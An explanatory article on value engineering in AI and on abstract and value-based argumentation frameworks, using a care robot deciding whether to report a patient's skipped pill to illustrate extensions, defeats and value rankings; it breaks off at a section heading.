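# Value engineering with abstract argumentation frameworks: how value-aware systems represent and resolve conflicts between values

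## What value engineering is and why it needs a way to handle conflict

Value engineering is a branch of artificial intelligence research that builds systems able to identify human values, act on them and explain behaviour in terms of them. (In manufacturing, the name has an older, unrelated meaning: a method of cutting a product's cost.) People hold many values, which often support different choices, so these systems need a procedure for deciding what to do when values conflict. One such procedure uses an argumentation framework, a graph in which the points are arguments and the arrows show which argument attacks which.

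### Values, value systems and norms

The word "value" has no settled definition. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, compare ten definitions, most of them from social psychology. Some theorists call a value a conception, others a belief, a principle or a conviction. They agree much more about what a value does, which is to guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable for a person or a group. Osman and d'Inverno keep the points of agreement, stay neutral on the rest, and define a value as an abstract concept that guides behaviour and whose exact meaning varies with context and over time. Safety, autonomy, privacy and fairness are values in this sense. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, give gender equality as an example of this dependence on context. At work it means equal pay and advancement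 for equal work, and at home it means dividing the chores evenly.

A value system is a set of values together with how important each one is to a person or group. A nurse and a patient may both care about safety and autonomy but have different value systems because they rank the two differently. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values is a common reference point in this research, includes ordering by relative importance in his definition of a value.

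A norm is a rule that permits, requires or forbids behaviour, and it may serve one or more values. Some norms are implicit and rest on social pressure. Others take the form of laws, hospital protocols or the community rules of a social media platform. Steels (2024), in *Values, Norms and AI*, the introduction to the first workshop on value engineering, places norms and values at two corners of a triangle and outcomes at the third. Outcomes here include both what a system does to its user and what the user does with the system. The relations run both ways along each side:

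- Norms influence outcomes, and outcomes satisfy norms.
- Values constrain outcomes, and outcomes abide by values.
- Values shape norms, and norms reflect values.

Steels calls a norm or an outcome value-aligned when it properly reflects the underlying values. A norm can be well aligned even when some outcomes are badly aligned. For example, YouTube's rules forbid recommending pornography to children, which reflects a value that most people share, but Steels points out that the platform has not managed to enforce them fully.

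Montes and colleagues treat outcomes as the link between norms and values. On their account, a norm is moral only to the extent that its effects agree with what the members of a society value. For example, a care home might require its robots to report every missed dose. This looks like a safety rule, but it would not promote safety if residents responded by hiding their pills from the robots.

Researchers differ on who can hold a value. Montes and colleagues attribute values to individual agents and norms to the society as a whole. Osman and d'Inverno also allow groups to have value systems, which raises the question of how to derive a group's system from those of its members.

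### Being aware of a value and being aligned with it

Steels distinguishes value awareness from value alignment, which concerns how a system behaves. A system is value-aware if it contains an explicit, formal representation of the values that determine its own behaviour or the behaviour it expects from users. Steels illustrates awareness without alignment with a driver in a hurry who knows the norm but drives through a red light after seeing no cars coming. A system can also be aligned without being value-aware. A text generator such as ChatGPT absorbs values from the human writing in its training data, and these may happen to match its users' values even though nobody has written them down in a form the system can reason with.

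One reason to represent values explicitly, even in a system that already behaves well, is that good conduct alone does not explain the system's choices. Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues (2024) make a comparison with firefighting in *Awareness in robotics*. Firefighters who have a clear picture of the building, the people inside and the materials on fire can choose a course of action and later explain their choice. A value-aware system would use a picture of the relevant values and norms in the same way. In a more everyday example from Steels, a user blocked on a social media platform could ask why and learn which community rule the post broke and which value the rule protects.

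The term has since been defined more strictly. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) defines value-aware AI as a system that must identify and understand a person's value system, abide by those values, and use them to explain both its own behavior and that of others. The hurried driver would not count as value-aware under this definition, because it requires abiding by the values. Osman describes value engineering as the field that builds such systems, and the definition divides the field's work into three tasks.

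The first task, identifying and understanding a value system, means learning which values matter to the people concerned and giving those values a formal meaning. Osman's group is attempting this with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona for the four principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice). Each case in their collection records an action and the patient's state before and after it. Doctors will mark which principles the action promotes, demotes or leaves unaffected, and an algorithm will then search for the formulae that best fit their judgements.

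The second task is to abide by the value system, which means choosing suitable actions for a single agent or suitable norms for a society of agents. The third is to explain behaviour in terms of values. Osman acknowledges that research on this task is still underdeveloped.

### The VALE workshops and the VALAWAI project

The field is young and small. Its main meeting is the VALE workshop, short for "value engineering", which began in Kraków in 2023 alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Steels sorts the first meeting's papers into four themes: frameworks for norms and values, detecting moral values, learning and engineering policies, and implementing norms in applications such as taxi scheduling and school placement. Two of the papers dealt directly with argumentation, one by bringing normative reasoning into it and the other by looking for moral values in political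 arguments.

The second workshop took place in Santiago de Compostela in October 2024, and its proceedings contain 16 full papers, according to the bookseller's description in Schweitzer Online's *Value Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The third, in Bologna in October 2025, led to 15 full papers from 19 submissions, according to the bookseller's entry for the next volume, Schweitzer Online's *Value Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The fourth met in Bremen in August 2026. The calls for the last two meetings, VALE 2025's *Value Engineering in AI (VALE Track)* and VALE 2026's *Value Engineering in AI (VALE Track)*, both list value-driven argumentation and conflicts between values as topics. However, none of the section titles in the 2024 and 2025 proceedings mentions argumentation, which is one strand of the field but not the dominant one.

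VALAWAI (Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence), a project that the Spanish National Research Council coordinates with about €3.9 million from the European Union, has supported much of this activity. Its applications are social media, social robots and medical decision-making. According to *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions* on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, the project's original objective was an AI component with "the same function as human moral consciousness". The members' later definition, in VALAWAI's *Value Awareness*, drops the comparison with consciousness and is nearly the same as Osman's. They add that an AI system may adopt the value systems its stakeholders provide, but that deciding on a value system must remain with humans. By 2026 the project was close to its final phase, and the European Innovation Council's *VALAWAI* described the remaining work as consolidating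 an open-source toolbox and validating value-aware AI in real settings.

Steels, though a member of the project, advises against rushing value-aware systems into real use until researchers know how to represent values formally without losing flexibility. Values can persist after the conditions that made them sensible have changed, and parliaments leave laws partly ambiguous so that courts can adapt them. A formal representation could remove that flexibility and increase technocratic control.

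### Why values pull apart, and what argumentation offers

Values can conflict even when a robot's task is modest. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders about a robot that would remind nursing-home residents of therapy sessions and guide them there, and found tensions among values. They also describe an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues gave two dilemmas to medical staff and caregivers. The two groups made similar decisions about an older adult who does not take medication despite a robot's reminders, but they disagreed about a bathroom camera that detects falls. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted to stop filming at once if asked, whereas the caregivers regarded observation as part of their duty of care.

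A single fixed ranking of values does not remove the difficulty of handling conflicts between them. Sorell and Draper, in a framework for home-care robots that Zhong and Schmiedel review, rank autonomy above five other values, including safety and privacy. When researchers presented the framework to focus groups of older adults and carers in several countries, the participants accepted the priority of autonomy except where safety was at risk. This exception is large because it covers the cases in which autonomy and safety conflict.

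Norms can also conflict. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated a medication-reminding robot with two built-in rules. The robot must not disobey the user, and it must report to a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder and then does not take the medicine. But their software scores an immediate report as equivalent to disobeying the resident, so following the second rule can mean doing something very close to what the first forbids. Ramanayake and Nallur let the robot make an exception to a rule when the opinions of an experienced care practitioner on similar cases support it and it fits a "character" that the designers set by adjusting numbers for autonomy, wellbeing and appetite for risk.

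Another solution is to compute a score. Osman and d'Inverno propose a simple measure of alignment that multiplies the degree to which behaviour satisfies each criterion by the importance of that criterion, then averages the products. In their example, a community satisfies one criterion to degree 0.5 with importance 1, and another to degree 0.9 with importance 0.5, which gives (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. But a community with 0.95 on the first criterion and 0 on the second would also get 0.475. The average lets success on one criterion offset total failure on another, and one cannot tell from the final number that this has happened. A designer can keep the components on file, but they are quantities, and nobody can object to a quantity as one objects to a reason, by pointing to a fact that undermines it.

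Argumentation works with the reasons themselves, and Osman and d'Inverno propose two uses for it in value engineering. First, the members of a group could argue and negotiate their way to a collective value system instead of calculating one from their individual systems, and some might revise their own values in the process. Second, a single agent could use argumentation to choose an action. Here Osman and d'Inverno cite the work of Trevor Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson, in which the strength of an argument depends on the social values it advances. An agent can then treat the considerations for and against an action as arguments that attack one another, and use its ranking of values to determine which attacks succeed.

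Montes and colleagues object that much of machine ethics treats values as labels on actions or options without explaining what the labels mean. The same objection applies to this second use, because tagging an argument "safety" does not show that the action would make anyone safer. The method therefore depends on someone attaching the right labels and on another part of the system defining what they mean.

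### The care robot and the skipped pill

The conflict between a patient's autonomy and wellbeing over medication is a common example in machine ethics. Ramanayake and Nallur trace it through Anderson and colleagues to Buchanan and Brock. In one of its many variants, which Robohub used for a reader survey, an elderly woman named Annie refuses her medication outright. The version here is small enough to work through by hand.

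A care robot detects that a patient has skipped a pill. The patient has asked the robot to keep such things private. Four arguments are relevant to what the robot should do.

| Argument | Content | Rests on | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Tell the doctor about the missed pill. | the value of safety | b |
| b | Keep it private, as the patient asked. | the value of autonomy | a |
| c | The doctor cannot act before tomorrow, so telling achieves nothing. | a fact | a |
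| d | An on-call line answers within the hour. | a fact | c |

An attack is a conflict directed from one argument to another, before anyone has considered how the values rank. Arguments a and b attack each other because the robot cannot both tell the doctor and keep the matter private. The attack from c to a goes one way only. If telling achieves nothing, the reason for telling loses its force, but the wish to keep a patient safe is no ground for doubting when the doctor is free. The attack from d to c is also one-way. The on-call line does not make the doctor available any sooner. What it removes is the step from the doctor's absence to the conclusion that telling is pointless. Written in one line, the whole graph is:

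d → c → a ⇄ b

Only two of the four arguments in the care-robot graph have a value. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018), which proposes a way to settle moral disagreements among the stakeholders of a device such as a smart home, also distinguishes arguments with values from those without. Its practical arguments concern norms and have values, while its epistemic arguments concern the state of the world and have none. In the care-robot graph, a and b are practical, and c and d are epistemic.

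The example's four arguments leave out much that a real robot would have to consider. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot has a third option, a follow-up reminder, though a robot that keeps choosing it ends up only logging the missed dose. Their wellbeing calculation also includes how important the medicine is and how many consecutive doses the resident has missed. The example doesn't rank safety against autonomy either, so the graph is the same for the patient and the doctor, even though they may well rank the two values differently.

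## Arguments, attacks and the sets that can be accepted together

The care robot can draw some conclusions from the graph d → c → a ⇄ b without being told whether safety matters more than autonomy. Nothing in the graph attacks d, the fact that an on-call line answers within the hour, so the robot can accept d and set c aside. The rules for this kind of reasoning come from a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995.

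### The framework as a pair

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defines an argumentation framework as a pair

AF = (AR, attacks)

in which AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs of those arguments. The pair (x, y) means that x attacks y. For the care robot:

AR = {a, b, c, d}

attacks = {(a, b), (b, a), (c, a), (d, c)}

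The definition leaves out everything else about an argument, including its wording, source and internal logic, so it applies to conflicts of any kind. Dung used it to reconstruct several logics that allow for exceptions, as well as solutions to cooperative games and the stable marriage problem.

Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, consider this simplicity a strength of the theory but warn against treating the theory as a complete model of argument. When people use it to draw conclusions from a body of knowledge, they first construct the arguments and attacks, then apply a semantics to determine which arguments to accept, and finally identify the conclusions those arguments support. Dung's theory covers only the middle step. No semantics will correct the mistake if the robot's designers omit a good argument or draw an attack in the wrong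 direction.

### Conflict-freeness and defence

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. Eight of the sixteen subsets of the care robot's four arguments are conflict-free: the empty set ∅, the four single arguments, and the pairs {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}.

Avoiding internal conflict is too weak a test of whether arguments can be accepted together. The pair {b, c} looks consistent (keep the matter private, since the doctor cannot act before tomorrow anyway), but d attacks c, and neither b nor c attacks d. Dung therefore also requires defence. A set S defends an argument x if, for every argument y that attacks x, some member of S attacks y. Dung calls x "acceptable with respect to" S, but Baroni and colleagues prefer "defends" as more intuitive. In the care-robot graph, b and c attack a. Since a attacks b and d attacks c, {a, d} defends a, but {d}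 alone does not.

An argument that an attack has ruled out can become acceptable again if another argument defends it. Researchers call this reinstatement. Suppose the patient had never asked for privacy, so that b drops out and the graph is the chain d → c → a. If the robot knew only a and c, it would have to give up a. Once it learns of d, which attacks c, it can accept a again and tell the doctor. In the full graph, d still defends a against c, but b also attacks a, so reinstatement makes it possible to accept a but does not guarantee it.

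A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. The care robot's framework has five admissible sets: ∅, {b}, {d}, {a, d} and {b, d}. The empty set is admissible because it has no members to defend. The set {b} is admissible because b attacks its only attacker, a. The set {a} is not admissible because c attacks a and nothing in the set attacks c.

Dung expresses defence as a function. The characteristic function F takes a set of arguments and returns every argument that the set defends:

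F(S) = {x ∈ AR : S defends x}

A conflict-free set S is admissible exactly when S ⊆ F(S), meaning that S defends all its own members. Adding arguments to S never removes anything from F(S), because the larger set still attacks everything S attacks.

If an admissible set defends another argument, adding that argument leaves the set admissible. Dung calls this the Fundamental Lemma. To prove it, let S be an admissible set that defends x. Adding x to S gives a set that still defends all its members, so it could fail to be admissible only if adding x created a conflict.

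- If a member y of S attacks x, then some member of S must attack y, because S defends x. That is a conflict inside S, which is impossible.
- If x attacks a member of S, or attacks itself, then some member z of S must attack x, because S defends both x and its own members. But S must then also attack z in order to defend x, and this is again a conflict inside S.

A reasoner can therefore build a position one defended argument at a time without retracting any, as long as the graph stays the same. *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (Young, 2018) gives full proofs for this part of Dung's paper, including those Dung omits as obvious.

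### Complete, grounded, preferred and stable extensions

Admissibility alone is too weak a requirement, because an admissible set can omit arguments that should be accepted. For example, {b} is admissible, but a robot that accepted only b would ignore d, which has no attackers. Dung defines four kinds of extension with stricter requirements.

A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. Equivalently, it is a conflict-free set S for which S = F(S), where F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends. It models a confident reasoner who believes everything they can defend.

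The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension and the most cautious position. In a finite framework, one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly until it adds no new arguments.

A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. It represents a reasoner who accepts as much as possible.

A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so it leaves no argument undecided.

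For the care robot, the grounded calculation takes two steps:

F(∅) = {d}

F({d}) = {d}

The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only d, the only argument with no attackers. The set {d} attacks c but not b, so it doesn't fully defend a. It doesn't attack a either, so it doesn't defend b. It cannot defend c, because nothing attacks d. The calculation therefore stops with {d} as the grounded extension.

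The table applies F to all eight conflict-free sets.

| Conflict-free set S | F(S) | Status of S |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | {d} | admissible |
| {a} | {d} | not admissible |
| {b} | {b, d} | admissible |
| {c} | {b, d} | not admissible |
| {d} | {d} | complete and grounded |
| {a, d} | {a, d} | complete, preferred and stable |
| {b, c} | {b, d} | not admissible |
| {b, d} | {b, d} | complete, preferred and stable |

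The preferred extensions are {a, d} and {b, d}. Baroni and colleagues get the same result for a graph of the same shape with different letters.

They also describe each extension by giving every argument a label. Members of the extension are "in", the arguments they attack are "out", and the rest are undecided. For the grounded extension, d is in, c is out, and a and b are undecided. The difference between "out" and "undecided" matters if the robot has to explain itself, because it has dismissed c and can say why, but it has dismissed neither a nor b.

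The grounded extension leaves out both a and b because each one's only defence against the other is its own counter-attack. Baroni and colleagues show that every argument in the grounded extension must have a defence that leads back to arguments with no attackers.

Dung proved that every stable extension is preferred, every preferred extension is complete, and every complete extension contains the grounded one. Each framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, though either may be empty. In a finite graph without cycles, the grounded extension is also the only complete, preferred and stable extension. The care robot's graph has a cycle between a and b, so these kinds of extension can differ.

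### The same robot without the on-call line

Now suppose there is no on-call line. Without d, the graph is c → a ⇄ b, and the grounded calculation runs as follows:

F(∅) = {c}

F({c}) = {b, c}

F({b, c}) = {b, c}

Nothing attacks c, so the robot accepts it. Since c attacks a, which is b's only attacker, {c} defends b. The grounded extension is therefore {b, c}, which is also the only preferred and the only stable extension. The robot should keep the matter private. It can conclude this without ranking safety against autonomy, because a fact has removed the reason for telling the doctor and the patient's request is the only reason for action left.

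If the robot later learns of the on-call line, it must drop c and can no longer be sure of b, even though d has nothing to do with privacy. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when a new premise can cancel a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Dung meant his theory to explain what the various nonmonotonic logics have in common.

Dung's paper opens with a quarrel that has the same structure as c → a ⇄ b. Two people, I and A, come from countries at war. I says that the two governments cannot negotiate because A's government does not recognise I's. A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either. I answers that A's government is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition. Nobody answers this, so both of I's arguments survive, just as b and c do. Dung sums up the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In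 the care-robot graph, c is likewise unanswered until d is added.

The verdict also depends on whether c and d attack each other or only one attacks the other. A retrospective published 25 years later under Dung's title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, includes a medical example in which the attack is mutual. Guidelines recommend one drug and a recent clinical trial supports another. Some experts say the trial rests on too little evidence, while others say the evidence is sufficient. These two claims contradict each other, so each attacks the other. Every argument in the example then has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. There are three preferred extensions.

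The care robot would be in the same position if c also attacked d. Its grounded extension would shrink from {d} to ∅, and {b, c} would become a third preferred extension. But the attack should run only from d to c, because d attacks only the link between c's reason and its conclusion. The retrospective uses the standard terms "undercutting" for this kind of attack and "rebutting" for a clash between two conclusions. A designer who models every disagreement as a mutual attack will leave the robot undecided on questions it could have settled.

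### Credulous and sceptical acceptance

If a semantics yields several extensions, a reasoner needs a further rule for judging individual arguments. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension, and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. Under preferred semantics, the care robot accepts d sceptically, accepts a and b only credulously, and rejects c. Credulous acceptance does not justify acting on all the accepted arguments together, since no extension here contains both a and b.

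Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics can include arguments that the grounded extension leaves out. Suppose a nurse reports seeing the patient take the day's only pill at eight, while a relative reports seeing the patient take it at nine. The two reports attack each other. Both also attack the argument that the patient must have skipped the pill because nobody saw the patient take it. That argument attacks the claim that there is nothing to tell the doctor. Each report belongs to one of the two preferred extensions, and both extensions include the claim that there is nothing to tell. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker. Baroni and colleagues use a graph of this shape to show how the two semantics differ. One might accept the shared conclusion because the witnesses disagree only about the time, or doubt both witnesses because they disagree, and the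 graph does not show which response is better.

The grounded extension is also easier to compute than preferred extensions, because the number of steps needed to find it grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. Bench-Capon reports in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* that deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large graphs. Deciding whether it belongs to every preferred extension is harder still. The difference is negligible with four arguments, but it could matter for a system that handles hundreds.

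### Dilemmas and paradoxes

The mutual attack between a and b is the shortest even cycle, a loop of attacks that passes through an even number of arguments. In *Dilemmas and Paradoxes*, Bench-Capon interprets even cycles as dilemmas. One can accept every second argument in the loop without contradiction, and there are two ways to do so. Dung's example is the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests he was not. The grounded extension is empty, and each argument forms a preferred extension by itself.

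For the care robot, grounded semantics accepts neither telling the doctor nor keeping the matter private. Preferred semantics allows either, but gives no reason to choose between them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, regard this as a gap in the theory. The same situation arises in law, where an arbitrary choice would be unacceptable. They propose to supply the missing reason by ranking the values behind the arguments.

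The two-way arrow does not represent what is at stake, so the graph would look the same whether the patient had skipped a vitamin tablet or a heart drug.

Suspending judgement is also harder for a robot than for someone wondering about Nixon. While the robot waits, it does not tell the doctor, so in practice it follows b. A designer who chose grounded semantics out of caution would therefore favour privacy in every such tie, unless the robot had another default, such as asking the patient again. If the robot picked one of the preferred extensions at random, it might tell the doctor one day and stay silent the next in identical circumstances.

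Odd cycles, by contrast, can leave no argument acceptable. In one of Bench-Capon's examples, Mary says that John's statement is false, John says that Robin's is false, and Robin says that Mary's is false. Anyone who believes Mary must disbelieve John, and so has no reason to disbelieve Robin, who says that Mary is wrong. The only preferred extension is empty, and there is no stable extension. Bench-Capon calls such cycles paradoxes. They can also affect arguments outside the cycle. If Mary's statement attacks another claim of John's, that claim cannot be accepted either, unless something outside the cycle defends it.

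Baroni and colleagues describe an alternative to this treatment, CF2 semantics, which allows a reasoner to accept any one of the three statements. Bench-Capon defends the standard treatment but concedes that his intuitions come from law, where a question has to be decided for one side or the other, and that people in other domains may reasonably disagree. Dung denies that the lack of a stable extension means the framework contains an error. His example is a matching problem with a love triangle, where no stable pairing exists for the three people, so the framework correctly has no stable extension.

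An odd number of rival options does not by itself create a paradox. If the robot had a second reminder as a third option, all three options would attack one another. Each could defend itself, so without any further arguments there would be three preferred extensions, one for each option, and the robot would face a three-way dilemma.

### Using the values themselves as nodes

The tie between a and b reflects a conflict between safety and autonomy, so a designer might be tempted to put that conflict into the graph directly. The simplest encoding makes the values themselves the nodes:

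safety ⇄ autonomy

Dung's definitions still give an empty grounded extension and two preferred extensions, {safety} and {autonomy}. But a robot that adopts {safety} rejects autonomy altogether, when it only needed to decide against autonomy for one pill. If the patient asks the next day for the bedroom door to stay shut, and nobody's safety depends on it, autonomy should prevail, but the robot has already labelled it "out".

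People usually still accept a value when they put a conflicting one ahead of it. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon imagines two people debating whether to raise income tax. One supports the increase to promote equality, and the other opposes it because enterprise should be rewarded. The first can agree that enterprise should be rewarded, but not at the expense of equality. If equality and enterprise are nodes that attack each other, no extension can contain both, so the graph cannot represent this person's view.

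A one-way attack from safety to autonomy would break the tie, but autonomy would then lose on every occasion, because {safety} would be the only extension. If ten values all attacked one another, every preferred extension would contain exactly one of them, so a value system containing several values could not be an extension.

Facts have no sensible place in such a graph either. Argument c, that the doctor cannot act before tomorrow, is an objection to telling the doctor. With only values to attack, c would have to attack safety:

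c → safety ⇄ autonomy

The grounded extension is {c, autonomy}. The robot would reject safety as a value because the doctor is away until tomorrow.

A single value can also support both sides. If reporting leads patients to hide their pills, safety is a reason to keep quiet as well as to tell. With only one node for safety, the designer would have to draw this conflict as safety attacking itself. No conflict-free set contains an argument that attacks itself, so the robot could never accept safety. If the nodes are arguments, the designer can add another one, "Keep it private so that the patient stays open about missed pills", which rests on safety and conflicts with a.

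The designer could draw a new graph of values for each situation and include only the conflicts that arise there. This would handle the bedroom door case, because safety would not appear in that graph. But to know whether safety and autonomy conflict on a given evening, the designer must know the options and which value each one serves. Arguments a and b contain this information, so the designer would have to work out the arguments first and then discard them. A new graph also would not help when one value supports both sides.

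It is better to keep arguments as the nodes and label them with their values, since one can still derive a graph of values from the result. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation (2011)* uses such a "value graph", in which an arrow runs from one value to another if some argument with the first value attacks some argument with the second. For a and b, this again gives safety ⇄ autonomy, but here the graph only summarises which values conflict in the dispute. Researchers use it to study how quickly acceptance can be computed. Arguments are still accepted or rejected individually, so even if the safety argument about tonight's pill is defeated, another argument based on safety can be accepted tomorrow.

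## How a ranking of values decides which attacks succeed

Dung's theory gives the care robot two preferred extensions, {a, d} and {b, d}, but no reason to choose between telling the doctor about the missed pill and keeping it private. A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) provides a reason by making an attack fail when the person judging the dispute ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Bench-Capon introduced the idea in 2002, drawing on the philosophers Chaim Perelman and John Searle.

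### Audiences and direction of fit

Perelman, whose background was in law, held that every argument addresses an audience and succeeds only if that audience accepts it. People can oppose each other over a decision without having made an "error of logic or calculation", because they may disagree about which rule applies, which ends to pursue or what a value means. Court cases are the model for such disagreements. Bench-Capon describes them in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*. Both sides may present sound arguments, yet the judge must still prefer one and justify the preference to the parties and the public. Perelman thought judges find this justification in the values the legislature wants to protect.

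A speaker may therefore need different arguments for different audiences. *Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) gives the example of Margaret Thatcher's tax cuts for high earners. The argument that people deserve to keep what they earn suited party conferences, where many listeners had high incomes. Most voters did not pay the higher rates, so the party told the country that the benefits would trickle down to everyone. Bench-Capon and Atkinson take Thatcher's two re-elections as proof that this worked, but the evidence is weak because election results depend on many issues.

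Searle explains why such disagreements can persist without anyone being mistaken. When people form beliefs, they try to fit their minds to the world. There is only one actual world, so enough information should settle a question of fact. But people deciding what to do try to fit the world to their desires, and they can want different futures. Searle calls this difference "direction of fit". He writes that even among perfectly rational people with perfect information, "rational disagreement will still occur". Atkinson and Bench-Capon see the same thing in the US Supreme Court, which decided almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018 by five votes to four, although the judges in the minority were not irrational and published their reasons.

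Bench-Capon and Atkinson use their own travel plans as an example. Trevor wants to fly from Liverpool to a conference in Paris because it is quicker, and Katie wants to take the train because it is more pleasant. Katie can choose the train while agreeing that the plane is quicker. A preference for comfort over speed explains her choice and helps predict her next one. A model could also allow her choice by requiring sceptical acceptance for arguments about facts and only credulous acceptance for arguments about actions, but this would show only that she has a choice, not why she chooses the train or what she is likely to choose next.

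*Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2007) quotes Searle's remark that people's preferences are typically the product of reasoning about what to do, so a theory cannot assume that they exist beforehand. A basic VAF makes this assumption by taking the ranking as an input. It can explain why someone who puts safety first should tell the doctor, but not why anyone should put safety first.

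### The five parts of the framework

A VAF adds three parts to Dung's pair:

VAF = (AR, attacks, V, val, P)

- AR and "attacks" are Dung's arguments and attacks, except that AR must be finite and no argument may attack itself.
- V is a non-empty set of values.
- val is a function that gives each argument one value from V, which accepting the argument promotes or defends.
- P is a set of audiences, each of which is a ranking of the values in V.

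P, the set of audiences, can contain every possible ranking of the values or only those of the people involved. Two values can be ranked in two ways and five values in 120. In the 2002 version of the theory, Bench-Capon used a single ranking as the framework's fifth element. Replacing it with a set of audiences lets one framework represent several people who judge the same arguments differently.

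To find one audience's verdict, one replaces P with that audience's preferences. For an audience p, the result is an audience-specific VAF:

(AR, attacks, V, val, valprefₚ)

The relation valprefₚ contains the pair (v, w) if p prefers v to w. It is transitive, so someone who prefers safety to autonomy and autonomy to cost also prefers safety to cost. It is also asymmetric (no two values can outrank each other) and irreflexive (no value can outrank itself).

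Audiences share the arguments, the attacks and the value labels, and differ only in how they rank the values. If the patient doubts that telling the doctor would make anyone safer, someone has to add that doubt to the graph as another argument, because it isn't a disagreement about ranking.

An argument x defeats an argument y for audience p if x attacks y and p does not prefer y's value to x's:

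x defeats y for p ⇔ (x, y) ∈ attacks and (val(y), val(x)) ∉ valprefₚ

An attack therefore fails only if the audience strictly prefers the target's value to the attacker's. It succeeds if both arguments have the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values. If there is only one value, or the audience has no preferences, every attack succeeds and the VAF behaves like an ordinary argumentation framework.

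Replacing "attacks" with "defeats for p" adapts Dung's definitions of conflict-freeness, defence, admissibility and preferred extensions to audience p. For example, a set of arguments is conflict-free for p if no member defeats another for p.

Under these definitions, a conflict-free set can contain two arguments even though one attacks the other, if the audience prefers the target's value to the attacker's. Bench-Capon and colleagues paraphrase such a position as "even though y, I will accept x". The attack must run only one way, because in a mutual attack the argument with the preferred value defeats the other. Some researchers object to accepting both arguments, since they may contradict each other.

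### Running the procedure on the care robot

One can find an audience's verdict in three steps:

1. Fix a ranking of the values.
2. Delete each attack whose target has a value that the audience prefers to the attacker's.
3. Evaluate the remaining graph as an ordinary argumentation framework.

For the care robot, argument a (tell the doctor) has the value safety and argument b (keep it private) has the value autonomy. Arguments c (the doctor cannot act before tomorrow) and d (an on-call line answers within the hour) are factual, so they have a special value, truth, which every audience must rank first. The two possible rankings therefore differ only in whether safety or autonomy comes second.

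| Attack | Attacker's value | Target's value | Safety over autonomy | Autonomy over safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d → c | truth | truth | succeeds | succeeds |
| c → a | truth | safety | succeeds | succeeds |
| a → b | safety | autonomy | succeeds | fails |
| b → a | autonomy | safety | fails | succeeds |

If safety ranks above autonomy, the remaining graph is d → c → a → b. Nothing attacks d, so the robot accepts it. Since d defeats c, the only attacker of a, the robot also accepts a, which defeats b. The preferred extension is {a, d}, and the robot tells the doctor.

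If autonomy ranks above safety, the remaining graph is d → c → a ← b. Nothing attacks b or d, so the robot accepts both, and they defeat a and c. The preferred extension is {b, d}, and the robot keeps the matter private.

Ranking safety first does not guarantee that the safety argument is accepted. Without the on-call line, the verdict is {b, c}, the same as before anyone ranked the values, because c defeats a under either ranking.

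Each ranking gives the care robot a single verdict because it breaks the cycle between a and b. Any cycle that contains at least two values breaks in the same way if the audience ranks them all. Somewhere in the cycle, an argument with the lowest-ranked value attacks an argument with a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails. Once no cycles remain, there is only one preferred extension.

No ranking of values can break a cycle in which every argument has the same value. Bench-Capon regards such a cycle as a sign of flawed reasoning, but the trip to Paris produces one from reasonable arguments. Trevor and Katie would both be bored travelling alone, which is a reason for both to take the train and equally a reason for both to fly. These two arguments attack each other, and both promote the value of avoiding boredom. Trevor ranks that value first, then speed, then comfort, which leaves him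 with two preferred extensions, one for each way of travelling together. Bench-Capon and Atkinson suggest that he could choose to fly because that extension also contains the argument from speed. This is sensible, but the definitions of a VAF do not include that step.

### Why truth ranks first

Every argument in a VAF must have a value, even one that states a fact. Bench-Capon therefore treats fact as if it were a value and requires every audience to rank it above all the others. Later papers call this value truth. If there is a train strike, for example, nobody can accept the argument for taking the train, however much they prefer comfort to speed.

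Without this requirement, the care robot could ignore inconvenient facts. Suppose there is no on-call line and an audience ranks safety above truth, and truth above autonomy. The attacks on a from b and c then fail. Only a → b remains, so the preferred extension is {a, c}. The robot would tell the doctor for the sake of safety while accepting that telling achieves nothing. Bench-Capon calls this denial of facts "wishful thinking", and Searle's direction of fit explains the error. A preference can guide a choice among possible futures, but it cannot make the doctor available tonight. If truth ranks first, c defeats a and the robot has to take the doctor's absence into account.

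If a designer labels a guess from an unreliable sensor as truth, that guess will defeat any safety argument it attacks, for every audience, unless another argument defeats it first. The framework cannot record that one factual claim is much more certain than another. When two factual arguments attack each other, they also have the same value, so no ranking of values can settle which one to accept.

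### Hal, Carla and the insulin

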